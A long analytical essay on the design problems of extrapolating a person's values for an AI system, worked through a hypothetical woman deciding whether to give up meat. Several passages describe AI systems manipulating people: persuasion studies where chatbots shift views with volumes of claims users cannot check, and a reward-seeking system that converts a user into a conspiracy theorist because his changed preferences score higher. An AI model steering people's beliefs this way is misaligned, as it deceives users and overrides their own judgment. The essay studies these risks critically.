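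Some of what looks like an order effect may also be learning. Someone who sees Push first might notice something about using people that also applies to Switch, and so reasonably judge Switch differently. Order can also carry meaning, since an insult followed by an apology is different from an apology followed by another insult. Learning seems an unlikely explanation for ethics professors judging dilemmas they have taught for years, but it may explain Mara's case. If her grandmother's story shows her what was missing from her view of the slaughterhouse, a procedure that removes the effect of order also removes some of what she learned.

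Participants in all of these experiments thought for only minutes. Schwitzgebel and Cushman are still inclined to believe that enough expertise would protect people from order effects. They wouldn't expect Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose articles helped make the trolley problem famous, to change her mind because she saw the cases in a different order. Years of reflection might protect Mara too. But the participants all saw everything on their list, whereas over several years, what a person meets first affects what she looks for next. If Mara starts with the slaughterhouse, she may join a group of activists and spend fewer Sundays with her grandmother. The experiments did not measure such effects, which could be larger than the ones they did measure.

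### Can one mind compare many lives?

Philosophers encountered the problem of order when they tried to say what makes a life good for someone. On full-information theories, what is good for a person is roughly what they would want for themselves if they knew all the relevant facts, including what each possible life would be like. Versions of this view go back to Henry Sidgwick. Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton developed it further. Mara, for instance, would have to know what it is like to host her family's Sundays for forty years, and to spend those years instead as a vegetarian whose relatives have stopped inviting her.

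J. David Velleman, in a 1988 article on Brandt's definition of "good", objected that there are many accurate ways to present the same facts, and that a person may respond differently to each. A film of the slaughterhouse and a written report on it could both be complete and correct, yet leave Mara with different wishes. The requirement of "full information" doesn't determine which to show her.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel asked how one person could come to know many lives from the inside. She might live them one after another, but then she brings the earlier lives into the later ones. Growing up in a close community that eats together every Sunday feels the way it does partly because one has not seen the alternatives, and someone who has already lived forty other lives cannot experience it that way. Sobel also considered a traveler who forgets each life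 before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This keeps the lives separate while she lives them, but she still has to compare the memories when they return, either in some order or all at once, which no human mind has had to do.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) adds that facts about a life may be available only from a particular point of view. The traits that let someone appreciate one life may prevent her from appreciating another. A version of Mara who could appreciate every life equally well might have to be so different from the actual Mara that it is unclear why the actual Mara should defer to her.

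A simulation could partly avoid this problem by running a separate copy of Mara for each life, all from the same starting point, so that no copy's experience would affect another's. But the copies still have to produce one answer. If they write reports for a final judge, that judge learns about the lives secondhand and still reads the reports in some order. If they vote, someone has to decide how much each vote counts.

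Order effects may not be errors at all. David Enoch has argued that people who think our wishes determine what is good for us have no good reason to idealize those wishes. Charging the batteries in a watch makes sense only because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. Similarly, if there is an independent fact about whether Mara should eat meat, an order that leads her away from it distorts her judgment. But if her verdict makes the answer right, it's hard to see how one order could lead her to a wrong answer.

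In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) defends the theories against this objection, despite his earlier criticism of them. He argues that we idealize so that a person responds to what an option would really be like. He compares this to finding out which ice cream someone likes best. We would have them cleanse their palate between flavors, make sure they were about equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that toothpaste didn't spoil whichever flavor came first. We can take all these precautions without knowing the right flavor in advance.

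This reply is convincing when an earlier experience gives a false impression of a later one. If Mara goes straight from the slaughterhouse to her family's table, nausea may give her a poor idea of what Sunday lunch is usually like, and a week's rest in between would be a fair precaution. But the memory may still spoil the meal a month later, and then it isn't obvious that it works like toothpaste. If she kept eating meat, she would have that memory at every meal. She could also understand both considerations fully in either order and still weigh them differently depending on which came first. A more accurate understanding would not remove that difference, because she isn't mistaken about what either option is like.

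A defender of full-information theories can accept that some questions have no determinate answer. Even if the order of considerations determines whether Mara gives up meat, perhaps no order would lead her to want animals to suffer for nothing, or to break with her family permanently. That would settle many practical questions, and a theory of what is good for her may not need to settle more. But a system that has to act on her behalf also needs a policy for the questions that remain open.

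### Averaging, unanimity and choice

The system could run the reflection in many orders and average the results. With equal weights in the update rule, Mara's two orders average to 0, which would make her indifferent, though she isn't indifferent after either of them. The result also depends on how much each order counts. If suffering comes first with probability p, the average is 0.16 × (1 − 2p), which favors meat when p is above one half and giving meat up when p is below it.

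There are defensible alternatives to treating all orders as equally likely, even though equal weights sound neutral. The actual Mara met her family's tradition in childhood, long before she heard about slaughterhouses. If we weight each order by how often it would occur in lives like hers, tradition nearly always comes first. Under the recency version of the rule, she would then give up meat.

The average also depends on what counts as one consideration. Suppose the designer splits tradition into three items: the recipe, the gathering and the memory of Mara's grandfather carving. Each has c = −1 and w = 0.4, and suffering remains a single item. The average over all orders falls from 0 to about −0.44, although nobody has told Mara anything new. A better model would give each of the three items less weight because they overlap, but then the designer has to specify how much they overlap.

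A more cautious approach is to keep only the verdicts that hold in every order. In the 2015 experiment, this would keep the average judgment that pushing is bad and discard the one about the switch, which seems about right. It also fits Yudkowsky's advice that a system should hold back when someone's extrapolated wishes diverge. Of the three remedies, it is the least likely to credit Mara with a firm conclusion that comes only from the order of the considerations.

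Whether every order gives the same verdict still depends on how the designer lists the considerations. With tradition split into three, Mara ends up in favor of meat even when suffering comes last, at −0.07, so the verdict now appears to hold in every order. The designer must also decide which schedules are acceptable. A schedule that packs all the harrowing films into a single sleepless week could overturn an otherwise unanimous verdict, and excluding it requires a judgment about what good reflection involves. A verdict can also hold in every order under one updating rule but not under another, and testing different orders under a single rule would not reveal this.

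When different orders lead to different conclusions, some default still applies. If the cautious default is to leave Mara's habits alone, her family keeps eating meat and animals continue to die for it. The designer could instead make the default whatever is easiest to reverse. That seems sensible for Mara, who can always go back to eating meat, but a dead animal can't be brought back, and which of these facts matters depends on the value in dispute.

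The last option is to let Mara choose the order herself. People do this whenever they decide what to read next, and it gives her a say that the other two remedies don't. But she makes the choice with the habits and loyalties she has now, before the reflection that was supposed to examine them. She may start with her grandmother's story because it is more comfortable. If she knows where each order leads, she is choosing the verdict along with the order, and if she doesn't, we learn little from her choice about which conclusion she would endorse.

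The system could tell her that her answer depends on the order and ask her to think again. In discussing his results, Schwitzgebel thought a warning like this could plausibly reduce order effects. He also thought it might strengthen them by making people more anxious to be consistent, and that judgments that became stable under such conditions could still be wrong. The warning would also become the last item in the sequence.

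Yudkowsky's formula has people's own wishes guide how the system extrapolates them, so a system following it would try to predict which order Mara would choose. It would have to base that prediction on the psychological model, including whatever the designer assumed about her taste for comfortable reading. Letting Mara choose limits the designer's influence only if the real Mara chooses, and she can choose her next book far more easily than she can choose the order for fifty years of simulated thought.

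## Persuasion and the line between insight and manipulation

Mara can't choose how the books she picks will change her. If her year of reflection includes a harrowing documentary about pig farming, an extrapolation procedure has to predict how far the film will move her. Someone also has to decide whether she watches it at all, and whether a change of heart it prompts should count. A designer can make all of these decisions without noticing, for example by training a simulator on people's reactions to whatever arguments they happened to come across.

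### What Mara gets to hear

As Velleman's objection showed, requiring full information doesn't settle how Mara should hear the facts. Somebody has to make the arguments and films that present them. If the designer limited her to arguments that people have already written down, the selection would be lopsided, because people who object to meat write books about it, while hardly anyone writes books defending meals like her grandmother's Sunday lunch.

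The system could write the missing defense of eating meat, but the designer has to decide how persuasive it should be. If the system makes it as persuasive as the best case against meat, the designer has assumed that both sides deserve equally persuasive cases. Nobody would want that in a debate about whether to torture animals for fun. If the system makes each case only as strong as the facts allow, it needs some measure of an argument's strength other than how far it moves Mara.

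Most designers would at least exclude false statements, and this rule would do a lot of good. But it would still allow a film made entirely of genuine footage from the worst farm in the country, which could mislead viewers about what most farms are like.

### Vivid footage and the update rule

Persuadability is how far a given argument or presentation moves the person in the psychological model. In the update rule from the last section, it is the weight w. Let a be the weight of animal suffering and b the weight of tradition, and suppose Mara starts at 0. If she considers suffering first, she ends at a(1 − b) − b. If she considers tradition first, she ends at a − b(1 − a). The average of the two is a − b, so if a designer averages over both orders, the verdict depends only on which consideration moves her more.

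Suppose Mara learns about the suffering from vivid footage. One designer thinks the footage gives her insight into what the animals go through, and gives it a weight of 0.6. Another thinks its vividness manipulates her, and reduces the weight to 0.2. Both give tradition a weight of 0.4.

| Treatment of the footage | Suffering first | Tradition first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight (w = 0.6) | −0.04 | +0.44 | +0.20 (gives up meat) |
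| Manipulation (w = 0.2) | −0.28 | −0.12 | −0.20 (keeps eating meat) |

The cautious policy of keeping only verdicts that hold in every order doesn't help here. It would throw out the first designer's result, because the two orders disagree, and accept the second designer's. The system would then report that Mara firmly wants to go on eating meat, although that firmness would come from the discount.

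Each designer has a decent case. Mara may have known for years that slaughter hurts animals without grasping what that means, just as someone might buy a piano instead of paying for malaria nets because he has never pictured the children who would die. But music and camera angles can also make one pig's death affect her more than a table of figures about a million, without telling her anything new. The smell of the roast and her grandmother's face are vivid too, and if the second designer also cuts tradition to 0.2, the average is 0. A designer who discounts only the footage assumes that nothing distorts the effect of tradition on Mara.

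Showing the real Mara the film would test the prediction but not the discount, because the second designer can agree that the film would move her by 0.6 and still correct that figure to 0.2.

### How far conversation moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence on expert persuasion, from four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated their agreement again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

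Compared with the control group, ordinary online workers moved people 4.7 points toward the proposal, and the best performers from a four-round persuasion tournament moved them 7.2 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them 8.3 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved people about 13 points, 4.6 more than the debaters did. Of the people who had opposed the proposal at first, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders. In a separate experiment, where people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity, an AI raised about 15 pence more per person than professional canvassers did.

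The AI's advantage seems to come from the number of factual claims it makes. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' message length and typing speed. Under those limits, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practiced against it. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at telling when a persuader was making things up.

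Treating every movement as insight would therefore be a mistake. Hackenburg and colleagues offer several explanations for why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might also be more likely to include the argument that matters to a particular person, in which case she has learned something. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case, and be persuaded by its length without learning anything. The data are consistent with all of these explanations, so a designer could fit Mara's weights to the data perfectly without knowing which kind of movement the weights describe.

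Most of the movement also faded. In September 2026 the researchers collected new ratings from 2,782 participants, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. They had not preregistered this follow-up, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.

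Mara would thus be several times as persuadable if a designer set her weights from same-day reactions rather than from reactions ten months later. The later figure looks like a better guide to her considered view. Still, people forget good arguments as well as bad ones, so an effect that fades isn't necessarily the result of manipulation. These were also single conversations between strangers about policy. Nobody knows whether the effects of years of such conversations would add up or cancel out, and a simulated reflection might consist almost entirely of them.

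### The novel and the bliss machine

A thought experiment from the debate about idealized values shows why it is hard to tell insight from manipulation, even with perfect predictions of how an influence would change someone. In it, you think of yourself as an altruist, and you learn that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists and would do the same to you. The novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors. Before reading it, you might well call its effect brainwashing, but afterward you would say it had shown you a more compelling way to live.

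The other case concerns a machine that produces bliss. People who use it come to regard time in the machine as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. Travel, good food and romantic love work on the brain in the same way, only less strongly. The users may have become addicts who approve of their addiction, or they may have discovered how good an experience can be, and the rest of us are missing it.

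More information doesn't help in either case, since we have stipulated exactly what will happen. The procedure still has to include the novel or leave it out.

### Tests for manipulation

One proposed test, which draws partly on the researcher Carl Shulman, treats influence as suspect if it would have worked regardless of its content. If an orator could convince you of anything, then his convincing you of a particular claim gives you no reason to believe it. The test gives some reason to be suspicious of AI persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which chatbots talked people out of conspiracy theories and others in which they talked people into them.

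But the test also flags attachments that hardly anyone wants to discard. Mara loves her family's Sundays because she grew up with them, and in another family she would have loved something else. The same goes for people's affection for their home towns. If a designer discards such influences, the weight on tradition falls to 0, and Mara gives up meat no matter how little the footage moves her. Meanwhile, the egoist novel passes the test, because a novel with a different message would not have had the same effect.

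The usual reason to distrust influence that works with any content is that it doesn't track the truth. As Enoch's objection to idealizing made clear, someone who thinks Mara's verdict is what makes the answer right can't use that reason.

Another common view is that manipulation bypasses a person's reasoning. This fits flattery and subliminal images well. It is harder to apply to the footage, because feeling distress at an animal's pain may be part of understanding that pain, and to the novel, which a person can read while thinking critically. The designer also has to specify what good reasoning looks like in Mara.

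A more practical test is whether the influence would persist if the person learned how it worked. If Mara found out that the filmmaker had added the screams in a studio, she might well discount the film, and researchers could check this by telling her. The test is appealing because she does the discounting herself. But some influences persist after disclosure without seeming any more legitimate. Users of the bliss machine, for example, know exactly what it does to them. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, earlier work has also not found that labeling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

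### Asking the person

The designer could also leave the question to Mara. The altruist would refuse to read the novel if asked beforehand, and respecting his refusal seems to protect him. But Yudkowsky's stubborn Fred would refuse to hear that the diamond is in box B, and a procedure that respected every such refusal could not correct anybody's mistakes. People who are asked afterward tend to approve of whatever changed them if it also changed the standards they use to judge it.

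Asking a person to explain her new view, as well as approve of it, may not show whether she has made it her own. One reason for doubt is *choice blindness*, people's failure to notice that someone has switched their choice for another. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). A hidden slip of paper then reversed the wording of two statements, so that someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now seemed to have supported it. The experimenter asked participants to read out some of their answers and explain them.

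69% of participants missed at least one of the reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally, at least once, for the opposite of what they had just said. People who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at noticing. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues similarly altered people's answers on political issues during a Swedish election campaign, and participants detected no more than 22% of the changes.

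Explaining their answers can change people's minds. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) altered some of the answers that 140 participants had given on a tablet. Participants corrected only half of the changes. Their attitudes were still shifted about a week later, and the shift was considerably larger among those the experimenter had asked to give reasons for their answers. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the result. So a procedure that has the simulated Mara write out her reasons every month may strengthen whatever view she holds at the time.

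These experiments are a limited guide to Mara. The trick gives people a false belief about what they said, which an honest argument doesn't do. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice the reversal, although nearly a third of reversals at the very ends of the scale still went unnoticed. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, run in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions, and found that people were less confident in the altered answers even when they hadn't noticed the alteration. Some trace of the original view seems to remain, and a designer might be able to use it. The experiments do show that a fluent defense of a view is weak evidence that a person reached it through her own judgment.

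### Comparing the person's possible selves

Another approach looks at how each version of the person would judge the result, rather than at the nature of the influence. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person who can be in various cognitive states, each with its own reward function. An AI system's actions can move the person from one state to another. In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want the system to show him conspiracy theories, but if it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more of them.

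Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can also describe a case where the influence looks desirable, although it seems obvious here that we should trust the original Bob. Bob might, for example, dread a language course, take it and come to love it. His preferences follow the same pattern in both stories, so no test based only on that pattern can tell them apart.

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives that a system might pursue when preferences can change, and finds a flaw in each. Coherent extrapolated volition is an example of what the paper calls "privileged reward", which evaluates everything by a single reward function that the designer takes to be correct. The paper finds nothing wrong with this if the designer chooses the function well, but that choice is normative.

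Several of the other objectives define influence by comparison with a baseline, which is how the person's preferences would have changed without the system. But the baseline isn't neutral, since advertisers and relatives would still have tried to influence Mara. Using it as the standard also means giving up on helping her change for the better in ways she wouldn't have managed alone. With extrapolation, there may also be no baseline for the simulated year Mara spends thinking about meat, because she may never spend such a year without the system.

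Under the most cautious of the eight, a way of acting is acceptable only if every self the person could become would like it at least as well as inaction. Suppose the system helps Mara's family find meat from animals that lived better lives. The Mara who values tradition and the Mara who would rather give up meat might both prefer that to no help. If the system turned her into a vegetarian, the traditional Mara would object, so that action would fail the test. The rule is sensible for an assistant acting on the real Mara, but it is much too strict for finding out what she would conclude on reflection, because the earlier self would usually have opposed a change of mind. Carroll and colleagues concede that even for an assistant, inaction may often be the only option that passes.

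### When the system searches for arguments

A small error in a designer's estimate of Mara's persuadability does little damage when her schedule contains only a few considerations. Suppose a single claim moves her toward giving up meat, and one designer gives it a weight of 0.05 while another gives it 0.01. Their predictions differ by 0.04. After 37 such claims, about as many as the AI made in a typical conversation, the first designer predicts that Mara has moved from 0 to 0.85, and the second predicts 0.31. Real people probably respond less to each additional claim, but the two designers would still disagree far more than they did after one.

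A system that searches makes this worse, because it can choose which claims to use and how to present them. Suppose the persuasiveness of different ways to present a case to Mara follows a bell curve. On average, the best of ten random presentations will be about 1.5 standard deviations more persuasive than the typical one. The best of a thousand will be about 3.2 above it, and the best of a million nearly 5. Psychologists who had measured Mara's reactions to a few dozen ordinary films would know very little about how she would react to presentations that extreme. If the psychological model overestimates how strongly she would respond to some odd kind of argument, the search will tend to pick that kind because of the error.

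If the system looks for the considerations most relevant to Mara, and measures relevance by how much they change her answer, it is looking for persuasive ones, even if nobody told it to persuade her. A goal that rewards satisfaction can have a similar effect. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, the system loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because Bob doesn't want it, and gains 100 for each later one, because by then he does. If the system adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, converting him produces a net gain by the third step. A system that scored Mara's reflection by how content she was with her conclusions might likewise steer her toward conclusions that are easy to be content with.

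The designer could restrict the search to arguments that a human might plausibly have made. That would rule out the most alarming cases, but it would also exclude any genuine insight that no human has had yet, and the hope of finding such insights is one reason to extrapolate.

### Turning persuadability down

If strong arguments are dangerous, a designer might make Mara hard to persuade, which would keep her close to her starting view. Suppose she starts at −0.5, fairly sure that she should go on eating meat. Averaged over both orders of the arguments, she ends at +0.08 with weights of 0.6 for suffering and 0.4 for tradition, and at −0.43 with a tenth of those weights.

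This protects her from the egoist novel, but also from every other influence. Her present opinion came from films, relatives and advertising that nobody screened for manipulation, and a low weight preserves their effects along with her better reasons. Carroll and colleagues describe the same problem in systems that evaluate everything by a person's initial preferences. A therapy chatbot built this way would encourage a client's unhealthy patterns of thought if he endorsed them at the start, even if he would inevitably question them later. If Bob is a conspiracy theorist when such a system first learns his preferences, it will act to keep him one.

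Low weights don't reliably preserve Mara's opinion, because small movements add up. If she meets the same two considerations fifty times, in random order each time, then even at a tenth of the original weights she ends at about +0.20 on average, wherever she started. To hold her opinion in place over fifty years of simulated thought, the designer would have to set the weights so low that she learned almost nothing. The designer could instead lower the weights only for influences that look like manipulation, but would then have to choose a test for manipulation.

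## Which part of a divided person counts as the self

A test for manipulation would screen outside influences on Mara, but she was torn between caring about animals and sharing her family's meals before anyone showed her a film. To predict what she would want, a designer has to decide how much each motive counts. The designer might call one of them her *true self*, the part of a person that we take to be who they really are, as opposed to impulse, habit or outside influence.

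### Fred and Steve

Yudkowsky discusses this problem using the case of Fred and Steve. In the easy version, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes murder is wrong. Killing Steve on Fred's behalf would not help Fred.

In the harder version, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and has to be stopped. The system looks inside Fred's mind and finds four things:

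- Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him. The talk of protecting others is rationalization.
- Fred believes that hatred is never a good reason to kill.
- Fred hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates no one. This hope will grow stronger over the years, even after he learns that celestial beings are a myth.
- If Fred hated Steve less, he would reject the plan and be horrified at his earlier self.

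Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. He calls this a medium-distance extrapolation, so Fred would need a lot of education and argument to see it. Yudkowsky suspects that if people routinely edited their own minds, we would find this case as simple as the diamond case, and Fred's regret after losing his hatred would seem just like his regret after learning that he had picked the wrong box.

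Few people will object to the result, so it is easy to miss how Yudkowsky reaches it. The fourth finding may not settle the question, because weakening Fred's scruples instead of his hatred might leave him glad to kill Steve and ashamed of having hesitated. The first finding shows that Fred's stated reason isn't his real one, but his hatred could still be as much a part of him as anything else. Fred's hope to outgrow his hatred breaks the tie, since he has no matching hope to outgrow his scruples. Yudkowsky assumes that a person's wish to be a certain kind of person has authority over the motives it would remove.

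He states this assumption fairly openly. He distinguishes the "human", which is what we are, from the "humane", which is what we wish we were, and he wants the extrapolation to include our aspiration to be humane. But the assumption is hard to accept in general. Another Fred, who grew up in a feuding clan, might pity Steve but believe that pity is never a good reason to spare an enemy, and hope to become a hard man who pities no one. If he had less pity, he would be disgusted by his earlier softness. By the same reasoning, this Fred's volition does not include mercy.

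Yudkowsky could reply that the second Fred's hope would fade as he learned more about the world. That may be true of most people like him, but it is a prediction that could be wrong. Someone who would reject the verdict on the second Fred even if his hope lasted must think that hatred is worse than pity, which is a reasonable view but not a fact about Fred's psychology.

### Desires about desires

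The best-known version of Yudkowsky's assumption comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People want things, and they also want some of their desires, rather than others, to move them to act. Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. When he takes the drug, it seems natural to say that the craving overpowered him. A willing addict, who is happy with his craving, acts on a desire that is his own. This account appeals to a designer because it distinguishes the two addicts without requiring a judgment about whether drugs are bad, so the person seems to choose which desires count as his own.

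If Mara wishes that the roast didn't tempt her, the model predicts that she would give up meat. If she instead wishes she could sit at her grandmother's table without feeling guilty, the model discounts her guilt rather than her craving, and predicts that she would keep eating meat. Many people in her place would have both wishes.

Gary Watson raised the main objection in *Free Agency* (1975). Desires about desires are still desires, and it isn't clear why they should represent the person any better than the others. If they need the support of a third-order desire, that one needs support too. Frankfurt thought a person could end the series by committing decisively to one desire, but Watson found this arbitrary because it doesn't explain why the commitment is special. He proposed looking at what people judge to be worth doing. This works well for an addict who sees nothing good in the drug.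 It works less well for Mara, who thinks animals and Sundays both matter, and it gives the wrong answer about the second Fred, who judges mercy to be weakness.

### A rational agent underneath

Economists have a similar problem when they try to give people what they prefer, because people's choices can change with how the options are presented. Behavioral welfare economists often treat this inconsistency as a mistake and work out what the person would have chosen without it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, for example, appeal to what people would choose with complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and no lack of willpower.

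The model works best for someone who intends to join a pension plan but for years never fills in the form. Few of us would say that the blank form shows what she really wants. Muehlhauser and Helm's suggestion that true values lie in the brain's deliberate system has much the same structure. If Mara picks the vegetable dish whenever she orders a week ahead, and gives in to meat only at the table, the model would probably predict that she gives up meat.

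Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this approach pictures a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. They see no psychological grounds for believing in this inner agent. Someone could have perfect information and reason without error, yet still want cake more when it is right in front of her. Mara, too, makes no mistake when she wants the roast her grandmother carries in. A designer who blames this on a lack of willpower has already decided that Mara's wish a week earlier was the real one.

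People may not have a finished set of preferences underneath their mistakes. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They suggest modeling people as *resource-rational*, meaning they make good use of limited time and thinking power. This is an improvement, because many apparent errors are sensible shortcuts. But a shortcut is sensible only relative to some goal, and we are trying to find out what Mara's goal is.

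### Motives that bargain

A third model drops the single inner agent and treats a person's motives as a group that has to reach an agreement. It is useful because it can find compromises. Suppose Mara's loyalty to tradition concerns only Sundays, while her conscience objects equally to meat at every meal. She could then eat meat only on Sundays. That would fully satisfy her loyalty, and far fewer animals would die. A model that assumes she has one true self would miss this compromise, although many people live by something like it.

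The compromise doesn't settle what to do about the Sundays. Suppose her conscience favors giving up meat with strength 0.8, and her loyalty favors keeping it with strength 0.6. If x is the share of Sundays without meat, conscience gets 0.8x and loyalty gets 0.6(1 − x). A standard rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the outcome that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, each measured against what that side would get without an agreement.

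If both sides get nothing without an agreement, the product is 0.48x(1 − x). This is largest at x = ½, so Mara eats meat every other Sunday. But if she keeps eating meat every Sunday without an agreement, as she does now, loyalty is already fully satisfied and no deal can improve on that, so x stays at 0. If she instead eats no meat until the two sides agree, x stays at 1 for the same reason.

The answer therefore ranges from never to always, depending on what would happen if the talks failed. The strengths 0.8 and 0.6 don't affect any of these results. Nobody can observe that fallback, because Mara's motives don't hold talks. Voting doesn't avoid the problem, because the result depends on how many motives the designer counts. Conscience and loyalty tie, but the meat-eating side wins if Mara's appetite also gets a vote.

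### No privileged part

In the last model, no single part of a person is the real self. The philosopher Joshua Knobe has written about Mark Pierpont, a devotee of the "ex-gay" movement who was himself attracted to men. In remarks collected in The Dish's *The True Self* (2011), the writer Noah Millman argues that the real Pierpont is the one in conflict, and that his desires and his repression "both come from him" rather than from the devil and society respectively.

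Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder defended this kind of view in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). One of their cases is Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that doing so is wrong. A theory that identifies Huck's real self with his principles would treat the best thing he does as a lapse. The whole-person view also handles the second Fred better, since his pity is as much a part of him as his clan's code.

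On this model, Mara is torn, and there may be no further fact about which side is really her. A system could tell her so and describe what she would lose either way, which seems to me a good answer for a friend to give. But a system acting on her behalf also has to do something about Sunday, and if it hasn't decided which side is her, it falls back on some default.

The model also implies that Fred's hatred is part of what Fred wants, which a defender can accept. Yudkowsky says he wouldn't murder Steve in any case, because he need not help people in ways that conflict with his own ethics. Builders could similarly forbid the killing for Steve's sake. This has an advantage over concluding that Fred never truly wanted it, because everyone can see that the builders have made a value choice. The approach is less useful in Mara's case, because builders may well disagree about her lunch even if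 they agree about murder.

### One weight can decide the answer

All this can come down to a single number. Let conscience pull Mara toward giving up meat with +0.8 and loyalty pull her the other way with −0.6, and let α be the weight on conscience:

verdict = α·0.8 − (1 − α)·0.6 = 1.4α − 0.6

A positive verdict means that she gives up meat. The sign changes at α = 3/7, or about 0.43.

| Treatment of her motives | α | Verdict |
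|---|---|---|
| Only conscience is the real Mara | 1 | +0.80 (gives up meat) |
| Both count equally | 0.5 | +0.10 (gives up meat) |
| Loyalty counts slightly more | 0.4 | −0.04 (keeps eating meat) |
| Only loyalty is the real Mara | 0 | −0.60 (keeps eating meat) |

Better data about Mara might improve the estimates of 0.8 and 0.6, but it would not determine α, which sets how much each motive *should* count. A designer who infers from her eating meat most weeks that α is below 0.43 is assuming that whatever she does is what she wants.

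Equal weights are less safe than they look because the verdict also depends on how the strengths are scaled, and nobody has a unit for comparing guilt about pigs with love for a grandmother. If another reasonable scale put loyalty at −1, the verdict would change sign at α = 0.56, and under equal weights it would be that Mara should keep eating meat. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that some values may not be comparable on one scale, and list alternatives that use several numbers or a range. If the designer says only that α lies between 0.3 and 0.6, the verdict on the original scale lies between −0.18 and +0.24, and the system should report that it has no answer. I think that is often the right thing to report, though it still depends on the range the designer chose.

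### Where observers see the true self

Ordinary people's judgments about which part of someone else is the real one depend partly on their own values. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people were more likely to see someone's true self in behavior they considered morally good than in behavior they considered bad. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, by De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, describes a related result about a man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but desires other men. Given the same facts about him, liberals were more likely to attribute the desire to his true self, while conservatives were more likely to attribute the belief to it.

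The first two of the 2014 studies had only 130 and 201 participants. *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality* (Lee and Feldman, 2025) repeated them with 803 Americans. In one study, participants read about people who had changed for better or worse, for example by overcoming alcoholism or by starting to mistreat ethnic minorities. On average, they attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the person's true self, compared with 2.14 of the four bad ones.

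The other study used politically charged changes, such as a sexist becoming egalitarian or an atheist becoming religious. Participants rated from 1 to 9 how much each change was due to the emergence of a true self that had always been there.

| Participants | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

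On a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1, this political effect rose from 0.04 in 2014 to 0.35 in the replication. The effect in the first study fell from 0.39 to 0.20, and Lee and Feldman had suspected that the original figure was too high. FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records their replication as successful and lists no others.

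The effect is a tendency with many exceptions. Participants attributed more than half of even the bad changes to the true self. In a story about a boss, 233 people saw the true self in a change for the worse and only 180 saw it in a change for the better, although a separate rating scale favored the good change. *The True Self*, a review of this research by Strohminger, Knobe and Newman (2017), mentions a man who approves of same-sex couples but is repulsed by them. Many participants thought both reactions belonged to his true self.

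De Freitas and colleagues looked for the tendency in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia, recruiting 712 people and analyzing data from 551 after an attention check. In every country, participants were more likely to see the true self in good changes than in bad ones, with an effect of 0.38 in the United States and between 0.27 and 0.29 elsewhere. But the samples outside the United States came from universities, and the check removed 40% of the participants in Singapore, so the study falls well short of showing that the tendency is universal. Strohminger acknowledges in *'True self' Journal Club* that several anthropologists and other commentators have questioned how well the finding generalizes across cultures.

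Even if the tendency is universal, cultures with different morals should place the true self differently. Strohminger and colleagues expect exactly that.

Another experiment by De Freitas and colleagues separates predicting what someone will do from judging who they really are. Among 280 Americans, misanthropes were more likely than others to predict that a reformed character would go back to his bad behavior, but they were just as inclined to see the improvement as his true self. A designer could therefore forecast Mara's behavior well and still rely on their own values to decide which part of her is her true self, and checking the forecasts would not reveal this.

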